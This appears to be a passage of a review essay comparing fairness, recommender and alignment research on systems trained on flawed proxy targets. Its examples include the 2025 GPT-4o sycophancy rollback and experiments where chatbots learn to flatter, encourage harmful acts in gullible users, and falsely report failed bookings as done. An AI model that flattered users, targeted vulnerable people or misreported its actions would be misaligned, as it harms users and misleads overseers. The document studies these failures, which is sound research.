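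*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a more ordinary way for a proxy that omits nothing to go wrong. People often choose things as a step towards something else, and a system that learns from their choices can treat the step as the goal. In an experiment by other researchers, an agent learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top rung, so the agent stayed there indefinitely.

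Marklund and colleagues prove, for a simple three-state example, that giving even slight credit for a step towards the real goal can lead to the worst possible result. This happens when the system can rarely reach the goal but can repeat the step without limit. They have not proved it for more complex settings. Clicking on a post is similar in some ways, because it is a step towards reading something worthwhile and a user can do it hundreds of times a day.

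### Changing the objective along the way

The designers in Theorem 2 choose a proxy once and never change it. YouTube and Facebook have changed their proxies repeatedly, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. In their extended model, a person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy or turns it off.

That alone guarantees nothing, because a careless robot might wreck well-being between two inspections for a tiny gain in revenue. The safest choice would be to turn it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is *efficient*, so it lowers an attribute only to spend the freed resources on the proxy. They then show that the proxy should contain the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the gain in utility per unit of resources spent:

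$$\text{sensitivity of } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

In the feed, the sensitivity to each attribute is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.25 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' original proxy was the right one. When all four attributes are at five points, each sensitivity is 0.1 and the designers should stop. If they didn't check until the fourth row, they would find 0.08 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.13 for the other two, and should switch the proxy to diversity and well-being.

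Theorem 3 guarantees that an efficient robot with such a proxy improves things, but only close to the current state. The robot must not change the world faster than people can check on it, and it must not prevent them from changing its objective.

They also consider a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. This prevents the loss, but in the feed example it also prevents any gain, because the budget is fully used and revenue and engagement quality are already in balance. Combining the two ideas works best. If the robot trades only between the most and least sensitive attributes, keeps the rest fixed, and gets a new proxy at each step, the world converges to the best possible state.

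To use this method, designers need to know which attribute they most want to increase at the moment. That is easier than measuring well-being precisely, but they still need some idea of how much well-being there is, and they left it out of the proxy because it was hard to measure. The model also assumes that whoever sets the proxy wants the highest total, but a company that had reached the last row of the table would have to give up nearly 30% of its ad revenue to get back to the third row.

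## Chatbots trained on user ratings

Chatbots such as ChatGPT learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, and people often give good ratings to answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting behaviour *sycophancy*: flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong. Both alignment researchers and people who had studied social-media feeds have worked on it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because of sycophancy.

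### From preferences to a reward

Developers usually begin by training a neural network to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, they then train it to imitate good answers to sample requests. After that comes training on preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and developers train a separate *reward model* to predict their choices. It typically gives each answer a score $r$ such that

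$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

An answer that the reward model scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons. In the final step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The construct is how good an answer is for the person who asked, which nobody records. The reward is instead a prediction of which answer a rater would choose, and that choice is itself a proxy for quality.

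Many chatbots also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which give the company a large supply of free labels. A thumbs-up is more deliberate than a click and closer to the star ratings that YouTube collects. Like a click, though, it records a reaction at one moment, usually before the person knows whether the advice worked. A bad proxy can also do more damage in a chatbot than in a feed, because training can push the chatbot towards whatever wording earns a good rating, while a feed can only choose among posts that people have already made.

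### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

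Suppose a man has stopped speaking to his sister because she forgot his birthday, and he asks a chatbot whether he was right. A balanced reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up. A reply that praises him for standing up for himself scores 0.5 and has a 90% chance. The balanced reply has the higher total, 1.10 to 0.95, if a thumbs-up carries half the weight of the main signal, but the flattering reply does, 1.85 to 1.70, if a thumbs-up carries one and a half times the weight. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights or say how much each change contributed.

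OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automated pre-launch evaluations looked good, but none measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. A trial with a small number of users found that they liked the update. The trial compared thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns, so it would have favoured the same flattery that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

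By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when its metrics look good, and to add a trial phase for volunteers.

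This is a clearer case of outer misalignment than the hospital score or Facebook's feed, because there is less doubt about what the developer wanted. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy.

### Training on simulated users

A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had reported experiments in which they trained a chatbot on user ratings alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, they trained the chatbot towards conversations with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones, then repeated the process with the new version. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in four settings.

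| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes encouragement | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Say the booking went through, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
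| Politics | Reveals an opinion in the question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into independent people, who rated sensibly, and a "gameable" minority with traits such as gullibility, who rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and give them this encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

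Training on ratings can favour harmful replies to gameable users even when they are a small minority. Suppose good advice earns a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of gameable ones, while harmful encouragement earns one from 10% and 90%. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone good advice earns a thumbs-up 78.8% of the time, and giving everyone encouragement earns one 11.6% of the time. Giving good advice to ordinary users and encouragement to gameable ones earns one 80.2% of the time. Training will favour this last policy because it scores highest, but a company watching the average would see only what looks like a small improvement of 1.4 points.

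Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models. In the therapy setting with 2% gameable users, the scores were the same as before training. Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies:

- They mixed in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the models' scores on the standard tests.
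- They had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer people away from making them, which is harder to notice.

The experiment used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. They designed the simulated ratings to reward harm, so the results don't show how many real people rate this way. OpenAI also combined user ratings with other signals, which should make such extreme behaviour less likely. The targeting result matters most for real products, because targeting needs only a few users who reward harm. It also requires the chatbot to have information about the person rating it, which it usually lacks when the raters are paid annotators.

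### Where the flattery comes from

Two papers from 2026 suggest that chatbots flatter people only partly because people reward flattery.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, examined three sets of human preference data. In the set Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. The gap was smaller in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena (8.6 points) and almost nothing in a survey of annotators in five countries (1.5 points). It was often largest when the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate. But when users made unfounded claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the annotators from five countries slightly preferred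 the less agreeable one.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the models' scores after supervised fine-tuning were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Even before any fine-tuning, the models gave up a correct answer under pressure from the user in 59% to 78% of cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more to blame than users' preferences.

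These findings don't rule out user ratings as a cause of the flattery in the GPT-4o update. The three open models learned from fixed sets of preferences, not from ongoing ratings by a product's own users. Developers also often use answers from existing chatbots for supervised fine-tuning, so some flattery in those data may come from an earlier model's preference training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed the preference data without training a model on them.

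In an experiment where a language model did the rating, the researchers showed how training can amplify a slight bias. They had Claude write marking criteria for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some criteria rewarded agreement anyway. Those for supportiveness, for example, gave credit for answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small model on each set of criteria and another on its opposite, and compared how much the two agreed with users who needed correcting. The gap was 0.3 points after 10 training steps and 2.95 after 1,000. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones had mixed results. Companies that replace human raters with automated ones can still end up rewarding flattery.

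### Current models and the people who use them

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so developers can evidently do a lot to reduce it. When the researchers added a paragraph describing the user, the rate rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This result is consistent with OpenAI's earlier statement that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although the users in the study were synthetic.

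*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. The figure seems to be in percentage points, since it matches the average gap across the paper's three sets of questions. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, which would put the models near 87%. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

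In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also trusted it more, were more willing to use it again, and rated its answers as better, by about 9% according to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Cheng and colleagues conclude that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement". Their evidence about engagement is what participants said they would do after one conversation, as the study did not track later use.

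*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, looking for ones that could lead people to false beliefs, value judgements that were not their own, or actions they might regret. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations, usually because Claude had validated what the person already thought.

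In a separate set of user-rated conversations, the risky ones received a thumbs-up more often than average. When users seemed to have acted on Claude's moral judgement or sent a message it had written for them, the share of thumbs-up fell below average. Some people who sent such messages wrote things like "it wasn't me". People who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, however, still rated their conversations favourably. Few users rate conversations, and the researchers could only infer from the text what people had done, but this is the most direct evidence that a rating given in the moment can differ from the same person's later view.

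The study also found signs of dependence. The Decoder describes users who consulted Claude about health, work or parenting over 40 to more than 300 exchanges and were distressed when they reached a message limit. One asked, "should I shower or eat first?" Anthropic found severe dependence in about one conversation in 2,500. Yang and colleagues note that people have linked sycophantic chatbots to delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, and that these cases led to lawsuits against OpenAI. These links don't establish that flattery caused the deaths.

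### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI's 2025 promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight resembles YouTube's move from watch time to surveys, and it has a similar limit. Judging by the Claude data, asking people later would identify messages they regretted sending, but it would miss people who had come to believe something false and were still pleased about it. OpenAI did not say how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

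Anthropic said in January 2026 that sycophancy had declined with each generation of its models but had not disappeared. It said that reducing sycophancy would not be enough, because users often ask the chatbot to make decisions for them. It also said that its safeguards mostly check single exchanges and can miss patterns that build up over weeks. Developers now also train on examples generated from written principles, so they depend less on human ratings than before. But Sharma and colleagues found that even a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

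### Who raised the alarm

Alignment researchers measured sycophancy well before the GPT-4o update. In 2022 Perez and colleagues showed that chatbots tend to repeat the opinions their users express. Perez's co-authors included Amodei and Olah, who had written about reward hacking in 2016, and Hubinger, who had introduced the term outer alignment. Williams and colleagues call their results "feedback gaming" and compare them with reward hacking.

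They also explicitly connect this to feeds, and expect commercial incentives like those behind recommender systems to shape chatbot training. Carroll had worked with Milli on the audit of Twitter's feed, and Milli is a co-author of the Meta paper on sycophancy.

Other warnings came from people who study how technology affects its users. Cheng and colleagues, who work in computer science, psychology and human-computer interaction, write about engagement and perverse incentives, as critics of social media do, and call for outside regulation. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* is a policy paper prompted by a New York Times article about people whose conversations with ChatGPT had sent them "spiraling". It instead defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, including by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate the answers. Research on such spirals, based on users' chat logs,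 appeared in 2026 at FAccT, the fairness researchers' conference.

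## Whether the communities found the same problem, and found it independently

Fairness researchers, critics of recommender systems and alignment researchers have all described developers who trained a system on a target that differed from what people wanted. The table compares their cases with the hypothetical feed in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the table, "harder optimisation" means predicting the target more accurately or acting on the predictions more aggressively.

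| Case | Wanted | Optimised | Who is harmed | Does harder optimisation widen the gap? | Does the system alter its own measure? | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care score | Medical need | Next year's spending | Patients who miss a place, disproportionately Black | No | Barely | Train on illness or avoidable cost |
| Crime forecasts | Where crime happens | Recorded incidents | Residents of heavily policed districts | Yes, if patrols follow recent records closely | Yes, through patrols | Filter out some of the crimes officers find |
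| Defendants' risk scores | Reoffending | Re-arrest | People the police arrest more readily | No | Partly, through who stays in jail | Check validity before fairness |
| YouTube | Viewers' satisfaction | Clicks, then watch time | Viewers, perhaps the public | Probably, for some videos | Yes, video makers adapt | Surveys and human raters |
| Facebook | Meaningful interactions | Weighted reactions, comments and shares | Users, and people the posts affect | Probably | Yes, publishers and parties adapt | Lower weights for reactions |
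| Twitter | What users value | Predicted engagement | Readers and the targets of hostile tweets | Unclear | Yes, through whom people follow | Rank by stated preference |
| Chatbots | Good answers | Ratings | Users and people close to them | Yes, with simulated users | Yes, through what the chatbot says | Other signals, and tests for flattery |
| Imagined feed | Four attributes | Two of them | Whoever values the other two | Yes, past a point | No | New proxies at intervals |

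The answers about real feeds are the least certain. The Twitter audit compared a ranked feed with an unranked one, so it gives only two points on a curve.

### The case for one problem

In every row, people wanted one quantity and developers optimised another. Amodei and colleagues describe a wrong objective as one that leads to harmful results when a system maximises it, "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Obermeyer and colleagues wrote of the health score that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". Both groups made the same claim, the first about machine learning in general and the second about a single product.

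Researchers in both fields also looked for the fault in the same way, by checking against a better stand-in for the real goal that the system had not been trained on. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the score with a count of illnesses, and the alignment researchers who studied over-optimisation in language models compared their proxy with a "gold" score.

The alignment categories fit real cases reasonably well. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, known for her audits of facial-recognition software, and Roel Dobbe found a real system that fit each of three of the five problems Amodei and colleagues had defined. They then examined what the definitions left out.

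Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of an incomplete objective can express some kinds of unfairness. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Sven Neth points out that the model's attributes can stand for the well-being of different people. If the proxy counts only some of those people, then by Theorem 1 a system that converges to the highest proxy score leaves everyone else with the lowest well-being the model allows. Neth compares the omitted attributes to people with no representative at a negotiation over fixed resources.

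This fits people who are missing from the data entirely. The health score included Black patients but in effect gave their needs too little weight. That is closer to another kind of proxy Neth describes, which includes everything relevant but weights it wrongly. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to such proxies.

### The case for two problems

Fairness researchers mostly ask who bears the error, and a total can hide this. Suppose one label gives two groups 60 and 40 units of benefit, and another gives them 50 each. Both total 100, so a designer who maximises the sum has no reason to prefer either. Neth allows the true utility function to include fairness, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

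Alignment researchers mostly worry that a system will keep searching for ways to raise its score until everyone loses. Hubinger and colleagues note that a trained system that does not search this way might never push a flawed objective far enough for the results to stop being good. Most systems that fairness researchers study do not search this way. The health score estimates next year's spending, but it does not search for ways to raise it.

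Neth gives two ways to measure the damage, and they help to separate these worries. In one of the paper's examples, people care equally about happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Neither can fall below zero, and resources are limited:

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best possible state has both at about 3.3, for a total of 6.6. Because beauty is hard to measure, a system maximises happiness alone and ends at $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$. If $s_0$ is the starting state, $s^*$ the final one and $u$ the true utility, then

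$$\text{ideal loss} = \max_s u(s) - u(s^*) \qquad\qquad \text{actual loss} = u(s_0) - u(s^*)$$

The ideal loss is about 2.4 wherever the system starts, but the actual loss depends on the starting point. If happiness and beauty both started at 3, the system has reduced their total from 6 to 4.25, a loss of 1.75 units of value. If both started at 2, the total has risen from 4 to 4.25, so using a bad proxy has left people slightly better off.

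The health score seems to have caused an ideal loss, meaning that it did less good than a better score would have, but not an actual loss, at least compared with a lottery. The 3% of patients ranked highest by the researchers' own cost model had 10.5% of the chronic conditions, three and a half times the share expected from random selection. Black patients would also have done worse under a lottery, since they made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. The complaint was that a better label would have helped them much more. Alignment researchers most fear an actual loss, which leaves people worse off than they would have been without the system.

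In May 2019, Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that work on feeds would help with the alignment of future human-level AI. They guessed that solving the problem for feeds would solve 1% to 10% of the larger one, but said they could imagine worlds in which the figure was 0.1% or 90%. They also warned that success with feeds could create false confidence if the techniques stopped working in more capable systems.

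### Whether the stand-in is at fault

Neth thinks the trouble with a proxy comes from what it leaves out combined with how hard somebody optimises it. Neth doesn't think proxies are bad in themselves, because people often have no practical way to measure what they care about. Neth proposes that a fixed proxy must eventually cause an actual loss if something it omits is above its minimum today and every possible state in which that thing is at its minimum is worse than today. In the example, this condition holds if happiness and beauty both start at 3 but not if they both start at 2.

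Optimization pressure explains much of the harm from feeds but less of the harm at the hospital, where spending was a flawed proxy for need from the start. Spending and need are fairly well correlated, and the hospital put hardly any pressure on the proxy because it used spending only to make predictions. If it had instead paid its managers to raise patients' spending, they would soon have found ways to do so that had nothing to do with illness. A feed is more like that hypothetical case, because it selects whatever will draw the most engagement, and people who post then supply more of it.

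The remedies differ accordingly. Neth's most practical suggestion is to optimise a proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and build a better one. OpenAI did roughly this, within days, with the flattering version of ChatGPT. This would not have helped the hospital, where nothing got noticeably worse. The score was less useful than it could have been, and someone had to compare it with patients' illnesses to find that out.

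### Misaligned for whom

One objection is that a company that earns money from watch time gets what it wants from a system that maximises watch time, so the system is not misaligned and the conflict is between the company's interests and its users'. Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident supports this objection, because it requires a human designer to have had a different objective in mind.

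Carnegie Mellon's *Recommender Systems II* (2019), a data-mining lecture, puts the conflict to students as a question. When will a system's owner prefer to recommend item $k$ over item $l$, even though user $i$ is less likely to choose it? If $r$ is the owner's revenue from an item and $p$ the chance that the user chooses it, the answer is whenever

$$r_k\, p_{ik} > r_l\, p_{il}$$

Suppose an online shop earns $3 on a pair of headphones and $1 on a book, and a customer has a 10% chance of buying the headphones and a 20% chance of buying the book. The shop expects to earn 30 cents from recommending the headphones and 20 cents from recommending the book, so it recommends the headphones. Because the shop has measured everything correctly, a better label would not change the recommendation.

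Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mostly set this conflict aside. They say that a system acts for a *principal*, who may be the user, the designer or the company. But the designers of their example feed care about the community's well-being as much as about ad revenue. That assumption makes the feed misaligned for the company as well, and critics would say that real companies lack this concern for well-being.

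Some companies changed their systems when they learned about a problem, which suggests that the old target was failing them too. YouTube dropped clicks as its target even though views immediately fell by a fifth. Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, and people used the site as much as before. OpenAI withdrew an update that its users had liked. The hospital is similar, because avoidable cost would have been a better label even for a buyer who cared only about saving money. In 2019, however, Facebook backed out at the last moment from a plan to cut the weight of all emoji reactions, and the shop with the headphones has no reason to change.

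The objection holds for some of the harm. It is also a reason to specify whose goals a system fails when calling it outer misaligned. If it fails the developer's goals, a better target may be enough. If it fails only the goals of users or outsiders, the developer is acting knowingly, and improvement depends on competition, law or giving those people a say.

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) argue in *What are you optimizing for?* that recommendations should serve users, designers and society as a whole, including people who never use the product. Driving directions, for instance, can send a stream of cars through a quiet neighbourhood. They also object that companies fix the problems their own staff notice, so staff and their friends get help first. As an alternative, they describe a volunteer food-delivery service that involved donors, recipients, drivers and employees in designing its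 matching software. The designers modelled each person's preferences, and the software used the models' rankings of the options as votes on each decision. According to the designers, the results were better distributed and people thought them fairer.

### What the dates and references show

Barocas and Selbst's article on hiring was circulating as a draft by October 2014, and the law professor James Grimmelmann reviewed it that November in *Discrimination by Database* (2014). Amodei and colleagues published their paper in June 2016, and Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *outer alignment* in 2019. Neither paper can have given fairness researchers the idea that the choice of target matters.

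Barocas and Selbst came from outside AI risk research, though they could in principle have met the problem in older writing on AI risk. In a 2014 online discussion that Neth quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a system often pushes the variables missing from its objective to extreme values, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In a statement for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, Barocas described his field as the implications of data mining for privacy and fairness, and Selbst described his as technology and civil rights. The slides of *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016), the lecture that linked target variables to construct validity, cite a 1995 work on discrimination by the communication scholar Oscar Gandy.

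Obermeyer and colleagues submitted their article to *Science* in March 2019, three months before Hubinger and colleagues' paper appeared. None of the 45 references in the *Science* article is to alignment research. They are to work in medicine, economics and fairness, except for one article by two Netflix employees about the company's recommender. Obermeyer and colleagues cite it as evidence that private companies invest heavily in better labels, at a time when critics were blaming recommenders for their choice of target.

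There is little sign that ideas moved the other way. Amodei and colleagues mention fairness, with one citation, in a list of concerns that they support but do not discuss. They also say that wrong objectives have received less prior work than some of their other topics. Barocas and Selbst had by then written at length about choosing the wrong target variable, but as a problem in employment law.

Reference lists show only what people chose to acknowledge. Both fields could also draw on the same older warnings from Wiener, Campbell, Goodhart and Kerr, and both used ideas from economics. Obermeyer and colleagues drew on work about when prediction is enough to guide a policy, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell drew on work about incomplete contracts, which cannot specify what should happen in every situation. Even with these earlier sources, the two fields probably reached the idea separately.

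Recommender engineers also had a separate history. YouTube's staff had found the problem with clicks as a proxy by 2012. Stray and colleagues report that by 2014 Yahoo and Facebook were using the time people spent on a page before coming back as a signal of quality. Facebook also compared how often people clicked on a post with how often they shared it, which helped identify clickbait.

Contact between critics of feeds and alignment researchers is easy to trace from 2019, when Vendrov and Nixon opened their post with quotations from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticises social media, and from a former Facebook vice-president. The post said that feeds caused addiction and political radicalisation. In 2021 they added a note that the evidence for such harms was quite weak, after a reader pointed this out.

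In *Human Compatible*, an October 2019 book about controlling advanced AI, Russell argued that a system that maximises clicks may learn to change people's preferences to make them easier to predict. Tests of YouTube and Facebook have not found large changes in opinion over weeks or months, though they don't rule out slower ones.

Stray and colleagues then brought the groups together. Stray and Steven Adler worked at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The other two were Vendrov and Nixon, whose employer had kept their names off earlier versions. One of their ideas carried over from the 2019 post to the 2021 paper. The post suggested sending users a monthly summary of how they had spent their time and letting them choose a better balance. The paper suggests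 showing people such a summary and asking how happy they are with it. Stray and colleagues add that the technology industry already used something similar, sometimes called "the regret test".

By then the communities were borrowing from one another and shared some researchers, so later ideas about feeds can't count as independent discoveries. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Tufekci on YouTube, Jacobs and Wallach on measurement, and an early version of the paper by Stray and colleagues, but not the health study. Smitha Milli, who led the work on Twitter, had written an alignment paper with Hadfield-Menell and Russell in 2017. Her co-author on the 2021 model of value, Moritz Hardt, had written a textbook on fairness with Barocas. Mullainathan worked on both the health study and the theory of impulsive users. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a workshop about feeds, included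 what it called the first bibliography of research on recommender alignment.

### What would have come anyway

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that two or more scientists usually make the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. He thought many apparent exceptions would also have had a second discoverer if the first had not published. If two groups find something separately, it would probably have been found without one of them.

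By that reasoning, fairness researchers and YouTube engineers reached several ideas without alignment research. Fairness researchers worked out that an accurate model can have the wrong target and that police records reflect where police patrol. They also found a remedy, which was to train the model on a different label. YouTube engineers found that clicks are a poor guide to satisfaction. The practice of asking people what they think is older still. Partnership on AI's report describes GroupLens, a recommender from the mid-1990s that asked readers of online discussion groups to rate posts with a single keystroke.

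The theorem about unlimited loss is a harder case. Economists had part of it by 1991, when Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that paying people for the tasks an employer can measure draws their effort away from the rest. This is close to Theorem 1, where a system strips resources from whatever its objective omits. But alignment researchers worked out the conditions under which *any* incomplete objective leads to arbitrarily large losses, and the rules for when to change it. Fairness researchers had little reason to look for these results, since a risk score does not keep changing the world to raise its own output.

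Fairness research also has no clear counterpart to the distinction between outer and inner misalignment, again because a predictor need not have a goal. It lacks one for the experiments that tracked a proxy and a gold score as optimisation increased, too. Alignment researchers measured flattery in chatbots in 2022, three years before a bad update made it obvious to the public, though users would no doubt have noticed it eventually.

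They also helped create that problem. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and others published a method for training systems on human comparisons, which chatbot developers later adopted. The formula that turns scores into chances of winning a comparison dates from 1952, and economists had for decades studied how to learn people's preferences. Someone else might well have combined these ideas, but nobody has shown that anyone was about to.

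If, as Merton argued, a would-be second discoverer gives up once the first has published, the lack of a second discoverer doesn't show that alignment research was necessary or that the idea was inevitable.

Alignment researchers may mostly have changed the timing of well-aligned feeds. Vendrov and Nixon thought well-aligned recommenders were inevitable, because companies would rush to build them once somebody had shown that they were practical and profitable. Their median guess was that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could bring that moment three years closer. They gave no date for when it would happen without extra effort, so nobody can check this estimate. They also put a 30% chance on their model being wrong in a way that would badly undermine the analysis. Platform experts at a later workshop agreed that engagement still dominated their rankings.

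## Why AI ethics and alignment research stayed largely separate

Fairness and alignment researchers rarely cited each other when they first wrote about wrong targets. Two recent studies suggest that their wider fields, AI ethics and AI safety, remain largely separate. Both studies found a gap, but their headline figures overstate its size.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, natural language processing, AI ethics and AI security. They searched these for 114 phrases typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then used a language model to discard papers that were not mainly about either subject. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety phrases, 2,959 only ethics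 phrases and 609 both.

They then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had co-authored one. They report that 83.1% of the links join people from the same field. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, the figure would be about 50% for two fields of roughly equal size.

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but this contradicts their own definitions. Each person's score combines the phrases in all of their papers, so when a safety researcher and an ethics researcher write a paper together, its phrases count towards both scores and at least one of the two becomes mixed. Two people who worked exclusively in opposite fields could never be linked, and the figure would have to be 100%. Of the people in the network, 51% had mixed scores,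 27% had used only safety phrases and 22% only ethics phrases. Roytburg and Miller must have sorted the mixed half into the two fields by some looser rule, perhaps by which kind of phrase each person used more often.

This way of assigning fields also makes co-authors more likely to share a field. If everybody wrote three papers, tossed a coin to decide the field of each one, and belonged to the field with at least two, then two people who shared one paper would belong to the same field 62.5% of the time, even though neither had any preference. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the field labels among the people in the network, which doesn't reproduce this effect. The effect in this example is too small to explain 83.1%, so people probably do prefer co-authors from their own field, but less strongly than the figure suggests.

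The study also measured how many steps separate two people. Co-authors are one step apart, and people who share a co-author are two steps apart. The table gives the proportion of pairs linked within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

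Roytburg and Miller emphasise that 16.9% of mixed pairs (one ethics researcher and one safety researcher) are linked within five steps, compared with 21.5% if the field labels are shuffled. But pairs of ethics researchers are even less likely to be linked within five steps, so much of the distance seems to come from ethics researchers working in small, scattered groups. At seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and same-field pairs is not statistically significant.

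They also call the connection between the fields fragile because the best-connected 1% of people lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains from one field to the other. But the figure is still 52.9% when the field labels are shuffled, so most of this fragility comes from the network's dependence on a few prolific people, and very little comes from the divide between safety and ethics.

The study counts "reward hacking", "objective misspecification" and "Goodhart's law" as safety phrases, and "algorithmic bias", "disparate impact" and "predictive policing" as ethics phrases. Two papers about the same kind of wrong target could therefore end up in different fields because they use different words for it. The study also leaves out preprints and Alignment Forum posts, where alignment researchers publish much of their work.

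### What silence means

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. The 3,555 papers they studied include every paper from the two main ethics conferences since 2018. Because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they took the safety papers from an existing collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

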